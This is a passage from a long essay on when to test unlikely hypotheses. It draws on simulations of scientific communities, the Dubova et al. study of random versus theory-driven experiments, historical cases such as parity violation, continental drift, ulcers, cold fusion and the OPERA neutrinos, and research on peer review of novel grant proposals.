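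They varied the better option's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the size of the community from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs per setting. In communities of ten making 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. At that rate, 1,000 trials give a misleading result only about 5% of the time. Larger communities gained little from sparse communication and took much longer. Rings of a hundred scientists always succeeded, while fully connected groups of that size succeeded 99.12% of the time, but the rings needed 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

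The advantage therefore appears only when the problem is hard, because the options are similar, the community is small or each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model. But they point out that withholding data from people is an odd remedy when data are scarce. They would prefer that scientists keep investigating both theories, or that the community require stronger evidence before dropping either one. Both approaches preserve the benefit without wasting any results.

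The more general idea, that a community should keep several options open for a while, has held up better. A psychology paper, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argues that sparse networks, noisy communication and individual inertia often help groups by keeping options open. Wu, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, found in simulations that agents who copy a randomly chosen better solution can outperform agents who always copy the best one, because the community surveys more solutions before it settles. These results support keeping a hypothesis under test, but they don't show how unlikely a hypothesis can be and still be worth testing.

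### Leaving the risk to others

The scientists in Zollman's first model don't consider their results' future value to anyone. Even if they did, they might still explore too little. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) used simulations to challenge the assumption that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. They conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky research would improve results in some situations.

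O'Connor (2017) summarises their explanation as a free-rider problem, in which every scientist would rather let others run risky experiments. For example, suppose eight clinicians would each cure one more patient if they knew whether a new drug works, but the clinician who tests it can expect to cure three fewer in the meantime. The test would give the group a net gain of five cures but leave the tester with a net loss of two, so nobody runs it, even though all eight agree on how likely the drug is to work.

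The simulated communities have eight members and two options. The worse option always pays 0. The better one pays 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so it often looks worse. Each scientist usually picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, and with a small probability ε picks the other. With two options, this is the same as mixing a uniform distribution into the choice itself, and an ε of 0.05 corresponds to giving the uniform part a tenth of the weight. The unpopular option still gets a share of the trials however low it ranks, as an unlikely hypothesis does when an agent draws hypotheses at random.

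The ring earned more than the fully connected group when agents explored little, but less when they explored more. This suggests that a designer who guarantees some exploration has less reason to restrict communication between agents, because bad results can't stop everyone from trying the unpopular option again.

These effects also depend on the problem being hard. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with exploration levels (ε) of 0.05 and 0.35 and 50 tries per round. By a normal approximation, 50 tries make the better option look worse about 22% of the time when the average payoff is 1, and less than 0.1% of the time when it is 4. The differences between the networks shrank as the average payoff rose, at both levels of exploration.

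### Random experiments against theory-driven ones

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman asked whether beliefs should guide the choice of experiments at all. A revised version appeared in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). The figures here come from the preprint.

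The simulated world is a cloud of points with 20 or 100 measurable properties, grouped into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. The points are like animals of an unknown species, with properties such as height, weight and memory. Communities of five or ten agents study this world. To run an experiment, an agent fixes one property, for example by asking for an animal of a certain height, and measures the others on the animal it gets. Its theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation into three or six numbers and then approximately reconstructs the observation from them. A better theory has a smaller reconstruction error.

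The agents chose experiments in one of seven ways:

- Confirmation: return to the neighbourhood of an observation that the agent's theory explains well.
- Falsification: return to the neighbourhood of one that it explains badly.
- Disagreement, the model's version of a crucial experiment: look near an observation on which two agents' theories differ.
- Two hybrids, which combine disagreement with confirmation or with falsification.
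- Novelty: look as far as possible from everything the agent has already observed.
- Random: pick the property and its value by chance.

Each community collected 300 observations. Dubova and colleagues then measured the theories' error both on the data the agents had collected and on 10,000 fresh samples from the whole simulated world. Across 9,060 simulations, they also varied how the agents communicated and how many properties the agents could measure. The table shows how each rule's average error differed from that of random choice, with those other factors held constant. A positive number means a larger error than random choice.

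| Rule for choosing experiments | Error on the whole world | Error on the agents' own data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | +262 | +158 |
| Disagreement + falsification | +582 | −282 |
| Falsification | +657 | −276 |
| Disagreement | +667 | −405 |
| Disagreement + confirmation | +720 | −431 |
| Confirmation | +1,228 | −433 |

Choosing experiments at random produced the most accurate theories of the world, and choosing them for confirmation produced the least accurate. The order was nearly reversed when the theories were judged on the agents' own data. Agents who tested what they believed collected a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain, so their theories looked successful. Dubova and colleagues call this an illusion of epistemic success. They doubt that it is ordinary overfitting, because communities with a smaller error on their own data tended, overall, to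 have a smaller error on the whole world, and the error on their own data was misleading only for comparing the rules for choosing experiments.

An agent under this illusion cannot detect it by checking how well its theory fits its own results. A designer could detect it by running a few randomly chosen experiments and using them only to score the agent's theory, as the simulation does with 10,000 fresh samples.

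Two further sets of simulations tested possible explanations for the theory-driven rules' poor performance. In 8,906 runs, the agents first trained on 10, 50 or 100 random observations each, but starting with a better theory didn't change the ranking. In another 4,191 runs, Dubova and colleagues compared random choice with novelty when data were scarce. The two were indistinguishable at first, so this comparison gives a laboratory that can run only ten experiments no reason to prefer either. Random choice did better after 40 to 60 observations.

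Diversity of theories helped Zollman's communities, but here groups whose members held more varied theories had larger errors. The two findings are compatible if the variety of the data is what matters. In the treatment model, someone has to believe in the new treatment before anyone collects data on it, while an agent choosing at random collects varied data whatever it believes.

### What random choice can and cannot replace

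None of the seven rules is credence-weighted, since the agents have no list of hypotheses and assign no credences. The disagreement rule comes closest to a pairwise reward with equal weights, because it treats the two theories alike regardless of the evidence for each. Confirmation and falsification depend only on how well one theory fits and don't reward separation. Random choice ignores hypotheses and is equivalent to a mixture with all its weight on uniform choice among experiments.

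All the other rules also included some random choice. The agents made their first ten observations at random and then chose at random 10% of the time. If each of ten agents gathered its own first ten, about 120 of the community's 300 observations were random, and theory-driven choice still did worse. This suggests that a small uniform mixture may not be enough. But Dubova and colleagues did not vary the 10%, so we can't tell from these runs how much it helped or whether 30% would have closed the gap.

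In the coin simulations of Meeter and colleagues, which seem to contradict this result, the experimenter had a complete list of hypotheses and knew exactly what each one predicted. Choosing tosses by expected information, the experimenter found the odd coin among twelve in a quarter of the tosses needed with random choice. An autoencoder that compresses a world of 30 clusters into three numbers is probably inaccurate everywhere, and an agent that relies on it to choose experiments will choose the wrong ones. Dubova and colleagues say that a learner can learn faster with targeted sampling if it starts with accurate knowledge of the problem.

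That makes their simulation more relevant to hypotheses nobody has thought of than to N, because N is on the list and the agent knows that Test 2 would reveal whether it is true. Choosing experiments at random is a slow way to reach Test 2. If it is one of 1,000 available experiments, ten random choices include it about 1% of the time.

Random choice can also work in a very large space, but only if nearby experiments have related results. With up to 100 properties, each with a range of 200 units, the simulated agents had as many as 20,000 settings to choose from at a resolution of one unit. Even so, 300 observations were enough because each one gave information about its whole cluster. The agents would need far more if a discovery depended on one exact setting. The measure of success also favours broad coverage because it scores every agent on the whole world, although a real laboratory may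 need only one part of it. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that communities of specialists might do better than their model suggests.

The simulation also assumes that all experiments require the same resources. In a real laboratory, a random experiment might need new equipment, while the next test of a familiar theory might take an afternoon. Dubova and colleagues accept that theory-driven experiments may be easier or faster, and they don't advise individual scientists to give them up in every case. Dubova told the Santa Fe Institute that it is too early for scientists to replace careful design with random choice.

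Someone must also decide which options to choose from at random. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a blog post about the preprint, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies charts and randomly picks the designs to compare, the task to set and the data to display. Even this researcher picks only data that suit the designs, so earlier knowledge still limits the options.

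### Communities without strawmen

The simulated scientists in these models are all honest, and none of them earns a reward for proposing a bad treatment or an absurd theory and then refuting it. The models can therefore show what a community gains by testing unpopular options, but they can't measure how well a reward scheme resists such strawmen.

Strawmen weaken the protection that exploration gives an unpopular option. In the exploring community of eight, each scientist has a 5% chance per round of trying the unpopular option, so somebody tries it about every three rounds on average. If the community adds 20 useless treatments and divides the same 5% among all the unpopular options, the average wait for the original one rises to about 53 rounds. Strawmen dilute N's share of a uniform mixture in the same way.

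The disagreement rule would be even easier to exploit. Its measure of disagreement, like Box and Hill's divergence, has no upper limit, so absurd predictions would attract experiments.

Choosing experiments at random would avoid all of these problems as long as the list of experiments stayed fixed, because the number of hypotheses would not affect the choice. But an agent that writes its own hypotheses usually proposes the experiments too. If it added 20 ways of peeling labels off tubes to a list of only Test 1 and Test 2, the chance of picking Test 2 at random would fall from one in two to one in 22.

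## Unlikely hypotheses in the history of science, true and false

Outside simulations, scientists have to decide whether to test an unlikely hypothesis before anyone knows whether it is true. Most experts once doubted that nature distinguishes left from right, that continents move and that bacteria cause ulcers, which all proved true, but they also doubted cold fusion and faster-than-light neutrinos, which proved false. How soon scientists decisively tested each claim seems to have depended more on whether anyone had a good test for it than on how unlikely it looked.

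### Parity violation

Until 1957, physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. They had accepted this principle, the conservation of parity, for about 30 years, according to NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*. The principle made two particles, the tau and the theta, hard to explain. They seemed to have the same mass and lifetime, but the theta decayed into two pions (a lighter kind of particle) and the tau into three, and a single particle could not decay both ways if parity was conserved.

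Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, reviewed the evidence for parity conservation. They found plenty for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but none for the weak force, which causes beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. This was surprising because experimenters had studied beta decay for years. Lee and Yang wrote C for the strength of the part of the process that respects mirror symmetry and C′ for the strength of any part that does not. The usual measurements depended on C² + C′² and never on the product CC′. The sum is 1 if C is 1 and C′ is 0, but it is also 1 if both are about 0.71, so the measurements could not show whether C′ was zero. In terms of the pairwise reward, D was 0 for all of them, as it is when Test 1 has to separate A from N.

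To detect C′, an experimenter has to measure something that a mirror reverses. Lee and Yang suggested lining up the spins of radioactive cobalt-60 nuclei and counting how many electrons leave along the spin and how many against it. Mirror symmetry requires the two counts to be equal.

Their colleague at Columbia University, Chien-Shiung Wu, heard about the idea in May 1956, months before the paper appeared. *October 1956* (2022), an American Physical Society history column, recounts that she dropped all her other plans to design the experiment. Working with low-temperature specialists at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, she had to cool the cobalt almost to absolute zero so that a magnetic field could line up the nuclei. Time's *Death of a Law* described the work as extremely difficult. By December Wu had enough data to show that more electrons left against the spin than along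 it. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reported the result and reached the journal on 15 January, about eight months after Wu heard about the idea.

Few other physicists were so keen. APS quotes Freeman Dyson, who later admitted that he had found Lee and Yang's paper interesting but lacked the imagination to see what it would mean if they were right. The encyclopedia article *Wu Experiment* quotes an interview with Valentine Telegdi, who ran another of the first tests. He recalled his senior colleagues asking why he should waste his time on something so unlikely, and he thought this was why few people wanted to do the experiment.

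After Wu's first results, the reluctance disappeared. Richard Garwin and Leon Lederman, also at Columbia, realised they could check her finding with a muon beam the university already had. They and a student, Marcel Weinrich, started late on a Friday night with a coffee can, a wooden cutting board and Scotch tape. Lederman remembered phoning people with the answer at six in the morning. The test was cheap, and they could probably have run it years earlier.

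Two physicists had raised the question years before. Kleppner (2015), in *Norman F. Ramsey*, writes that Ramsey was preparing a lecture at Harvard and expected his colleague Edward Purcell to ask for the evidence that parity is conserved. Neither Ramsey nor Purcell could find any. They published a paper in 1950 suggesting tests and then searched for a violation themselves, but they looked in the strong force, using neutrons, and found nothing.

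Evidence of parity violation had existed for even longer. *The Violation of Parity Conservation* (Franklin, 2005) describes experiments from the late 1920s in which Richard Cox and his collaborators bounced beta-decay electrons off two gold targets and counted more on one side than on the other. Their Geiger counters were unreliable, and some runs showed no effect. Cox's student Carl Chase replaced the counters with an electroscope and saw the asymmetry in almost every reading. Other physicists knew of the anomaly, but nobody, including the experimenters, connected it with parity. One of the experimenters later said that they knew almost nothing about the subject.

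### The odds in Feynman's bet

Several physicists were willing to bet against Lee and Yang. Franklin quotes Wolfgang Pauli as ready to bet "a very large sum" on symmetric results in January 1957, when Wu already had her data. *Parity Quotes*, from Today in Science History, cites a colleague who remembered Pauli's relief that nobody had taken the bet, since he could stand to lose his reputation but not his capital. Felix Bloch offered to bet his Stanford colleagues his hat, and later said he was lucky not to own one.

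None of this provides a credence. A large bet at even money would show only that Pauli considered a violation less than 50% likely.

Richard Feynman's bet with Ramsey is a more useful example because it had odds. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Richard Feynman by Charles Weiner* (1966), Feynman recalled that Ramsey had asked him whether to look for parity violation in beta decay. Feynman told him to do the experiment but expected it to find nothing. He turned down a bet at 100 to 1 and accepted one at 50 to 1. In his later memoir, *Surely You're Joking*, Feynman says that he proposed the bet himself, at the same odds. APS gives the stakes as $50 to $1, and Franklin adds that Feynman paid.

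The odds of the bet are therefore well supported, but they may not have expressed Feynman's real opinion. Ramsey told Franklin that Feynman put the odds at a million to one or longer but wouldn't bet that much on anything. This is hard to reconcile with Feynman's own story, in which he thought a violation unlikely but took the possibility seriously.

If Feynman was betting to make money, his two decisions put limits on his credence in a violation. He could expect to gain by risking $50 to win $1 only if he thought the chance of losing was below 1 in 51, or 1.96%. Since he refused to risk $100 to win $1, he presumably thought the chance was above 1 in 101, or 0.99%. That range includes the 1% in the example of hypothesis N.

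Suppose that an experiment like Wu's settles the question without error. The pairwise reward at 1 in 51 is

(1/51) × (50/51) = 0.019,

and the expected information gain is

(1/51) × log₂(51) + (50/51) × log₂(51/50) = 0.139 bits.

At a probability of 1 in 101, the reward is 0.0098 under the pairwise rule and 0.080 bits under information gain. A question with two equally likely answers would earn 0.25 under the first and 1 bit under the second. At the 50-to-1 odds Feynman accepted, testing parity would have earned about a thirteenth as much as such a question under the pairwise rule and about a seventh as much under information gain.

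In the earlier example with costs, an agent ran a test only if its expected reward exceeded 0.024 under the pairwise rule or 0.097 bits under information gain. An agent using the pairwise rule would not have run Wu's experiment at either credence. An agent using information gain would have run it at 1 in 51 but not at 1 in 101, so a small disagreement about the odds would have decided whether it discovered parity violation.

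Ramsey thought that a chance of about 1 in 50 was enough, because the discovery would be so important. Testing parity had a higher expected value than testing B, the established rival with a credence of 39%, if the discovery was worth more than about 20 times as much as confirming B (0.39 × 51). Few physicists would have disputed afterwards that it was. But Ramsey never ran the experiment, even though he had the right idea, odds and argument.

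Correcting the selection weights would also have made the test more attractive. The table gives the pairwise reward for a test of parity, with violation and conservation as the only hypotheses.

| Selection weights | Credence 1 in 51 | Credence 1 in 101 | Credence 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences | 0.019 | 0.0098 | 0.000001 |
| Floor of 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Uniform mixture, 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
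| Tempered prior, β = 1/2 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 0.001 |

All three corrections raise the reward above the cost of 0.024 at the odds of the bet, but the tempered prior does not at the odds that Ramsey attributed to Feynman.

Garwin and Lederman's sudden interest also makes sense in these terms. If someone starts with a credence of 1 in 51 and hears of a positive result from a test with a 10% error rate, their credence rises to 15% and the pairwise reward for another test rises from 0.019 to 0.129. Credence weighting under-rewards the first test of an unlikely truth, but it rewards the next tests well once the first succeeds.

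### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, to similar fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. Most geologists believed that continents did not move and that plants and animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank. Nobody seems to have recorded the odds they gave Wegener's hypothesis, but the hostility to it was plain. At a symposium in New York in 1926, one speaker repeated the complaint that accepting it would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again.

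Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested tidal forces and a weak force linked to the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too small. Jeffreys also proposed giving exact laws a positive credence, an idea Shimony later took up. Although he proposed a minimum credence for serious hypotheses, Jeffreys went on rejecting continental drift into the era of plate tectonics.

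In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below might carry the continents, which is close to the modern view. Oreskes argues that American geologists objected largely to Wegener's way of reasoning, because he seemed to start with a grand theory and then collect evidence for it.

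The Carnegie Institution in Washington paid for the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to test the hypothesis in South America, where he spent several months in 1923 and found rock sequences that closely matched those in South Africa. His findings persuaded few opponents, because land bridges or similar conditions in both places could also explain the similarities.

Measuring the movement directly would have been more decisive. Wegener relied on longitude readings that appeared to show Greenland moving west by metres a year, but better measurements later contradicted them. The Atlantic widens by about two centimetres a year at that latitude. Suppose longitude readings had a standard deviation of ten metres. After 20 years, the true shift would have been 40 centimetres, or 0.04 of a standard deviation, which gives a D of only about 0.016. A geologist in 1930 could therefore have taken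 Wegener very seriously and still had no good experiment to run. Even if an agent gave drift and fixed continents equal weight, the pairwise reward would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.004, less than half of what Test 2 earned with a credence of 1% in N.

The evidence that settled the question of continental drift came from the sea floor, mostly from surveys made for other purposes. After the Second World War the US Navy paid for ocean surveys because it needed to know the waters where submarines operated. Scientists also towed magnetometers, which the military had developed to find submarines. By the early 1960s the surveys had revealed long stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge explained the stripes by supposing that new sea floor forms at underwater ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and then moves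 outwards. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper.

This explanation predicted that the stripes on the two sides of a ridge should mirror each other. By 1966 surveys in the Pacific had shown that they did, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years. By 1966 the hypothesis was 54 years old, and much of the delay was due to a lack of instruments.

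### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Around 1980, most doctors thought that too much acid, often made worse by stress, caused ulcers of the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the small intestine). Drugs that reduced acid healed the ulcers, but the ulcers tended to return when patients stopped taking the drugs. Hardly anyone expected bacteria to live in stomach acid.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, joined him two years later, and in 1982 they examined samples from 100 patients. Their attempts to grow the bacteria failed until the laboratory happened to leave some dishes untouched over the Easter holiday, which gave the slow-growing colonies time to appear. They found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost all the patients with duodenal ulcers and most of those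 with stomach ulcers.

In 1983 the Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's submission to its annual meeting, although it accepted most of the others. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and became ill. He developed an inflamed stomach, not an ulcer, so his experiment could not have proved that the bacteria cause ulcers. The popular account, in which the medical establishment dismissed both men until this experiment proved it wrong, is only partly true.

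The physician Kimball Atwood calls the story a myth in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004). *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters from Warren and Marshall in 1983 and their full paper in 1984, and researchers in other countries soon found the same bacteria. Doctors still lacked evidence that killing the bacteria cured ulcers. In 1988, Marshall and his colleagues published a trial in which duodenal ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria, but in only 21% of those who had lost them. After further trials, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. That was twelve years after the first cultures, but much of that time went to trials that had to follow patients for a year or more.

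The longer delay came earlier, after a 1954 study. Pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, but the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for them in samples from more than a thousand patients and found none, probably because his stain did not show them well. Zollman's paper on transient diversity uses this episode as its main example of a community abandoning a true hypothesis after a misleading result.

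Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's article and concluded that researchers had largely given up on the bacterial hypothesis before he published. His study may have kept them from returning to it, but does not seem to be why they dropped it. If they are right, the case looks closer to N, which nobody tests because it already seems unlikely, than to Zollman's community, where a bad result ends the testing.

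Some doctors did act on the idea. From the late 1950s, John Lykoudis, a Greek physician, treated ulcer patients with a mixture that included antibiotics, and he claimed good results. The authorities fined him, and he could not publish his findings in a leading journal. He did not run a controlled trial, so other doctors had little reason to believe him.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell on a laboratory bench. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than chemical reactions could explain.

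Physicists had good reason to doubt that fusion had produced the heat. Nuclei repel each other so strongly that fusion normally requires very high temperatures. The familiar fusion reaction would also have released roughly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone near the cell.

Even so, laboratories around the world began tests within days. If true, the claim meant almost unlimited energy, and a chemist could try the experiment with a small cell and a power supply. On 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, a team from Caltech reported at a physics meeting in Baltimore that its cells had produced neither excess heat nor signs of fusion. Other negative results followed that spring. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive and advised against creating a special programme. Nobody knows exactly what the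 checks cost, since much of the work used borrowed time and existing equipment. The state of Utah set aside $5 million for cold fusion, much of which went to a research institute that closed in 1991.

Norman Ramsey, one of the panel's two chairmen, insisted on a preamble to its report. The preamble acknowledged that cold fusion was hard to rule out completely, because even its supporters said the experiments worked only some of the time, and that a single valid episode, however short, would be revolutionary. Ramsey had made a similar argument about parity, that a small chance of a discovery is worth pursuing if the discovery is big enough.

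Most physicists considered the question of cold fusion settled by the end of 1989, but a few groups continued to study it for decades. Google later spent about $10 million on a project in which some 30 researchers looked for it again with better instruments. In 2019 they reported that they had found no evidence of it.

### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Over the 730 kilometres between the two laboratories, that put the neutrinos 18 metres ahead. The team had timed about 16,000 neutrinos over three years and estimated the chance of a random fluctuation that large at around one in a billion.

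Einstein's theory of relativity does not allow this, and there was also direct evidence against it. In 1987 astronomers had detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away a few hours before they saw its light. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. The British physicist Jim Al-Khalili promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result was correct. As with Bloch's hat, we can tell that he was confident but not what odds he would have given.

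An equipment error could also have produced the early arrivals, so the tiny chance of a fluctuation did not make the claim likely. Suppose a physicist gave faster-than-light neutrinos a credence of one in a million before the announcement, and thought there was a 1% chance that such a complicated measurement contained an undetected timing error of this size. The announcement should then have raised the physicist's credence to about one in 10,000.

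The OPERA team asked other physicists to look for mistakes. It also repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result, which ruled out one kind of error. In February 2012, five months after the announcement, the team disclosed a loose fibre-optic connection that had delayed a timing signal, and a clock that ran slightly fast. In March a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, reported that its neutrinos travelled at the speed of light. By June all four experiments in the underground laboratory agreed on this. The beam and the detectors already existed, so the checks mainly required extra beam time and labour.

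Credence weighting would have worked well here. The pairwise reward for distinguishing faster-than-light neutrinos from an equipment error was only about 0.0001, while the reward for distinguishing two equally likely faults, such as a bad connection and a wrong clock, would have been up to 0.25. An agent using this rule would have looked for the fault, and finding it would also have settled whether the neutrinos were faster than light.

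### Kuhn on why resistance helps

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, thought that science depends on this kind of resistance. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that scientists mostly work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. They use it to solve puzzles and do not normally try to refute it. When a result doesn't fit, they usually suspect the equipment or the experimenter first. Many experienced scientists resist a new paradigm, some for the rest of their lives. Kuhn noted that Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death.

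Kuhn did not regard this resistance as a lapse in scientific standards. Scientists who resist are confident that the old paradigm will eventually solve its remaining problems, and without that confidence they would not do the detailed work that makes a paradigm useful. That work also helps them find faults. Physicists noticed OPERA's 60-nanosecond discrepancy because they knew to within a few nanoseconds when the neutrinos should arrive. If scientists dropped a theory at every anomaly, they would waste most of their time on equipment errors like the loose cable behind OPERA's result.

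The tau-theta puzzle fits his account well. Experimenters found it by measuring masses and lifetimes more precisely, and Lee and Yang questioned parity conservation only after other explanations had failed. Yang said in his Nobel lecture that frustration had driven them to it.

Beta decay fits Kuhn's argument less well. The argument depends on routine work eventually exposing a paradigm's faults, but 30 years of routine measurements could not have revealed that parity was violated, since they gave the same results whether parity held or not. Physicists discovered the violation because observations of other particles happened to lead them to question parity. Resistance can protect a paradigm indefinitely when routine work never tests it against its rival, as with the endless questions about versions of A.

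In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn added that scientists who share values still apply them differently, and that this helps the community spread its risks. Some take up a new idea early while others defend the old one. Wu and Pauli, for example, knew the same physics but made different decisions. A laboratory that runs fifty copies of one agent lacks this variety, so Kuhn's reasons for tolerating resistance among people do not apply to it unless the variety comes from another source.

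### What the famous cases leave out

Parity violation, continental drift and *Helicobacter* are famous because the unlikely hypothesis was true. Historians seldom write about the many doubtful ideas that researchers tested for a week and dropped, and nobody has counted them. If these three successes came from 300 serious but unlikely hypotheses, the success rate was 1%, but if they came from 30,000, it was 0.01%. The three cases are equally compatible with both rates. Famous failures such as cold fusion and OPERA don't correct the imbalance, because ordinary failed hypotheses don't get that kind of publicity.

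These histories also leave out cases in the opposite direction, because a true hypothesis that nobody ever tested leaves no success for a historian to describe. The true hypotheses they include were all eventually tested, so the histories can show delay but not permanent neglect, which is the failure that matters most for credence weighting.

Feynman's bet shows how much selection matters. Suppose physicists underrate unlikely hypotheses by a factor of five, so that a claim they put at 1 in 51 is true 5 times in 51. In a bet picked at random from a complete record of such bets, the favourite would then be five times as likely to have lost as it would be if physicists were calibrated. But people retell Feynman's bet because he lost, so his loss is almost no evidence about how well physicists judge unlikely claims in general.

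The length of a delay depends on where a historian starts counting. Experiments confirmed parity violation about eight months after Wu heard of the proposal, seven years after Purcell and Ramsey questioned parity conservation, and nearly thirty years after Cox saw more electrons go to one side than the other.

The case histories are better evidence about how delays arise. A single well-documented case can show that an obstacle is possible, even if it cannot show how common it is.

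### Which cases different weights would have changed

The ulcer case gives the best support for a correction. Bacteria had been considered a possible cause for decades, antibiotics were widely available by the 1950s, and a trial needed only patients and time. If doctors gave the hypothesis a credence of about 1%, any of the three corrections would have raised the reward for testing it roughly five- to sevenfold, as in the example of N. But a single antibiotic often fails to clear *Helicobacter*, so an early trial could easily have come out negative. A rule that withdrew protection after that one failure would have led researchers to abandon a true hypothesis, much as they gave too much weight to Palmer's negative result.

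For parity, the corrections could have made a difference only before 1956, since Wu ran the test without them. How much they helped would have depended on how broadly the designer grouped the hypotheses. If the designer had treated "parity fails somewhere" as one family with one floor, Purcell and Ramsey's search with neutrons would have looked like a fair test of it, and the floor would have expired. The hypothesis that parity fails in the weak force would then have lost its protection too, until somebody explained why the neutron result didn't count against it. Lee and Yang gave that explanation in their paper, where they calculated that even the very precise neutron measurement was too coarse to reveal a violation confined to the weak force.

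Continental drift would have gained little from extra weight before the 1950s, because a larger weight multiplied by a D close to zero still gives almost no reward. The broad survey of the sea floor helped instead, since geologists could use it for a question its sponsors had not asked. An agent would have had a better chance of finding the magnetic stripes if it had chosen some of its measurements without regard to its hypotheses, as the random experimenters did in Dubova's simulations.

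Cold fusion and OPERA needed no correction. Scientists tested both almost immediately, despite very low credences, because the stakes were enormous and the tests were feasible. The danger was that testing would go on too long. Suppose that by 1990 the credence in cold fusion had fallen to one in a million, as in the last column of the parity table. A floor or a uniform mixture would then reward another experiment nearly as much as at Feynman's odds, while a tempered prior would give it almost no reward.

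An expiry rule would stop this, but the rule can fail if supporters say that the experiment works only sometimes, as they did with cold fusion, because then no failure seems to count as a fair test. A designer could require whoever proposes the hypothesis to state in advance how often the effect should appear. If they said one cell in ten, 44 failures in a row would have less than a 1% chance under the hypothesis, and the designer could then end its protection.

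## How research funders treat novel proposals

Research funders keep records of thousands of ordinary projects, whereas historians remember the unlikely hypotheses that succeeded or failed spectacularly. Most funders use peer review, in which experts score each proposal and the scores largely determine which experiments take place. Grant review is therefore the best-measured human system for allocating experiments by expert belief. It resembles credence weighting only loosely, because reviewers also consider whether the applicant can do the work and how much the answer would matter.

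### Scores for highly novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied reviewers in a real competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas about hormone-related disease and received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. These evaluators rated each proposal's impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it or what other evaluators thought.

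To measure novelty, a librarian assigned each proposal keywords from the standard index of medical research. A proposal counted as more novel if more pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in a published paper. With other characteristics held constant, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

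The 2.67-point estimate is less secure than the random assignment of reviewers suggests. Nobody can vary a proposal's novelty without changing the proposal, so the estimate depends on statistical controls for topic, length, the applicant's record and other factors. Without controls, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The controlled estimate also uses only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their controls leave little room for hidden differences in quality, but they can't rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average.

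Random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effect of expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. The nearest evaluators scored about one point below the most distant. This gap did not depend on how novel the proposal was, so a very novel proposal read by close specialists would probably lose points both for its novelty and for its closeness to their field.

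Evaluators did not disagree more about novel proposals than about others. Most agencies rank proposals by average score, which ignores disagreement among reviewers. A proposal scored 7, 7 and 7 has the same average as one scored 10, 10 and 1, although the second has two enthusiastic supporters. In an experiment described in *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers choosing between hypothetical projects tended to prefer those that divided reviewers. This preference was weaker, but still present, when budgets were tight. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), based on 354 evaluators' assessments of 101 entries in a NASA robotics challenge, argues that a mix of expertise helps organisations recognise innovations.

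### Novelty, risk and low credence

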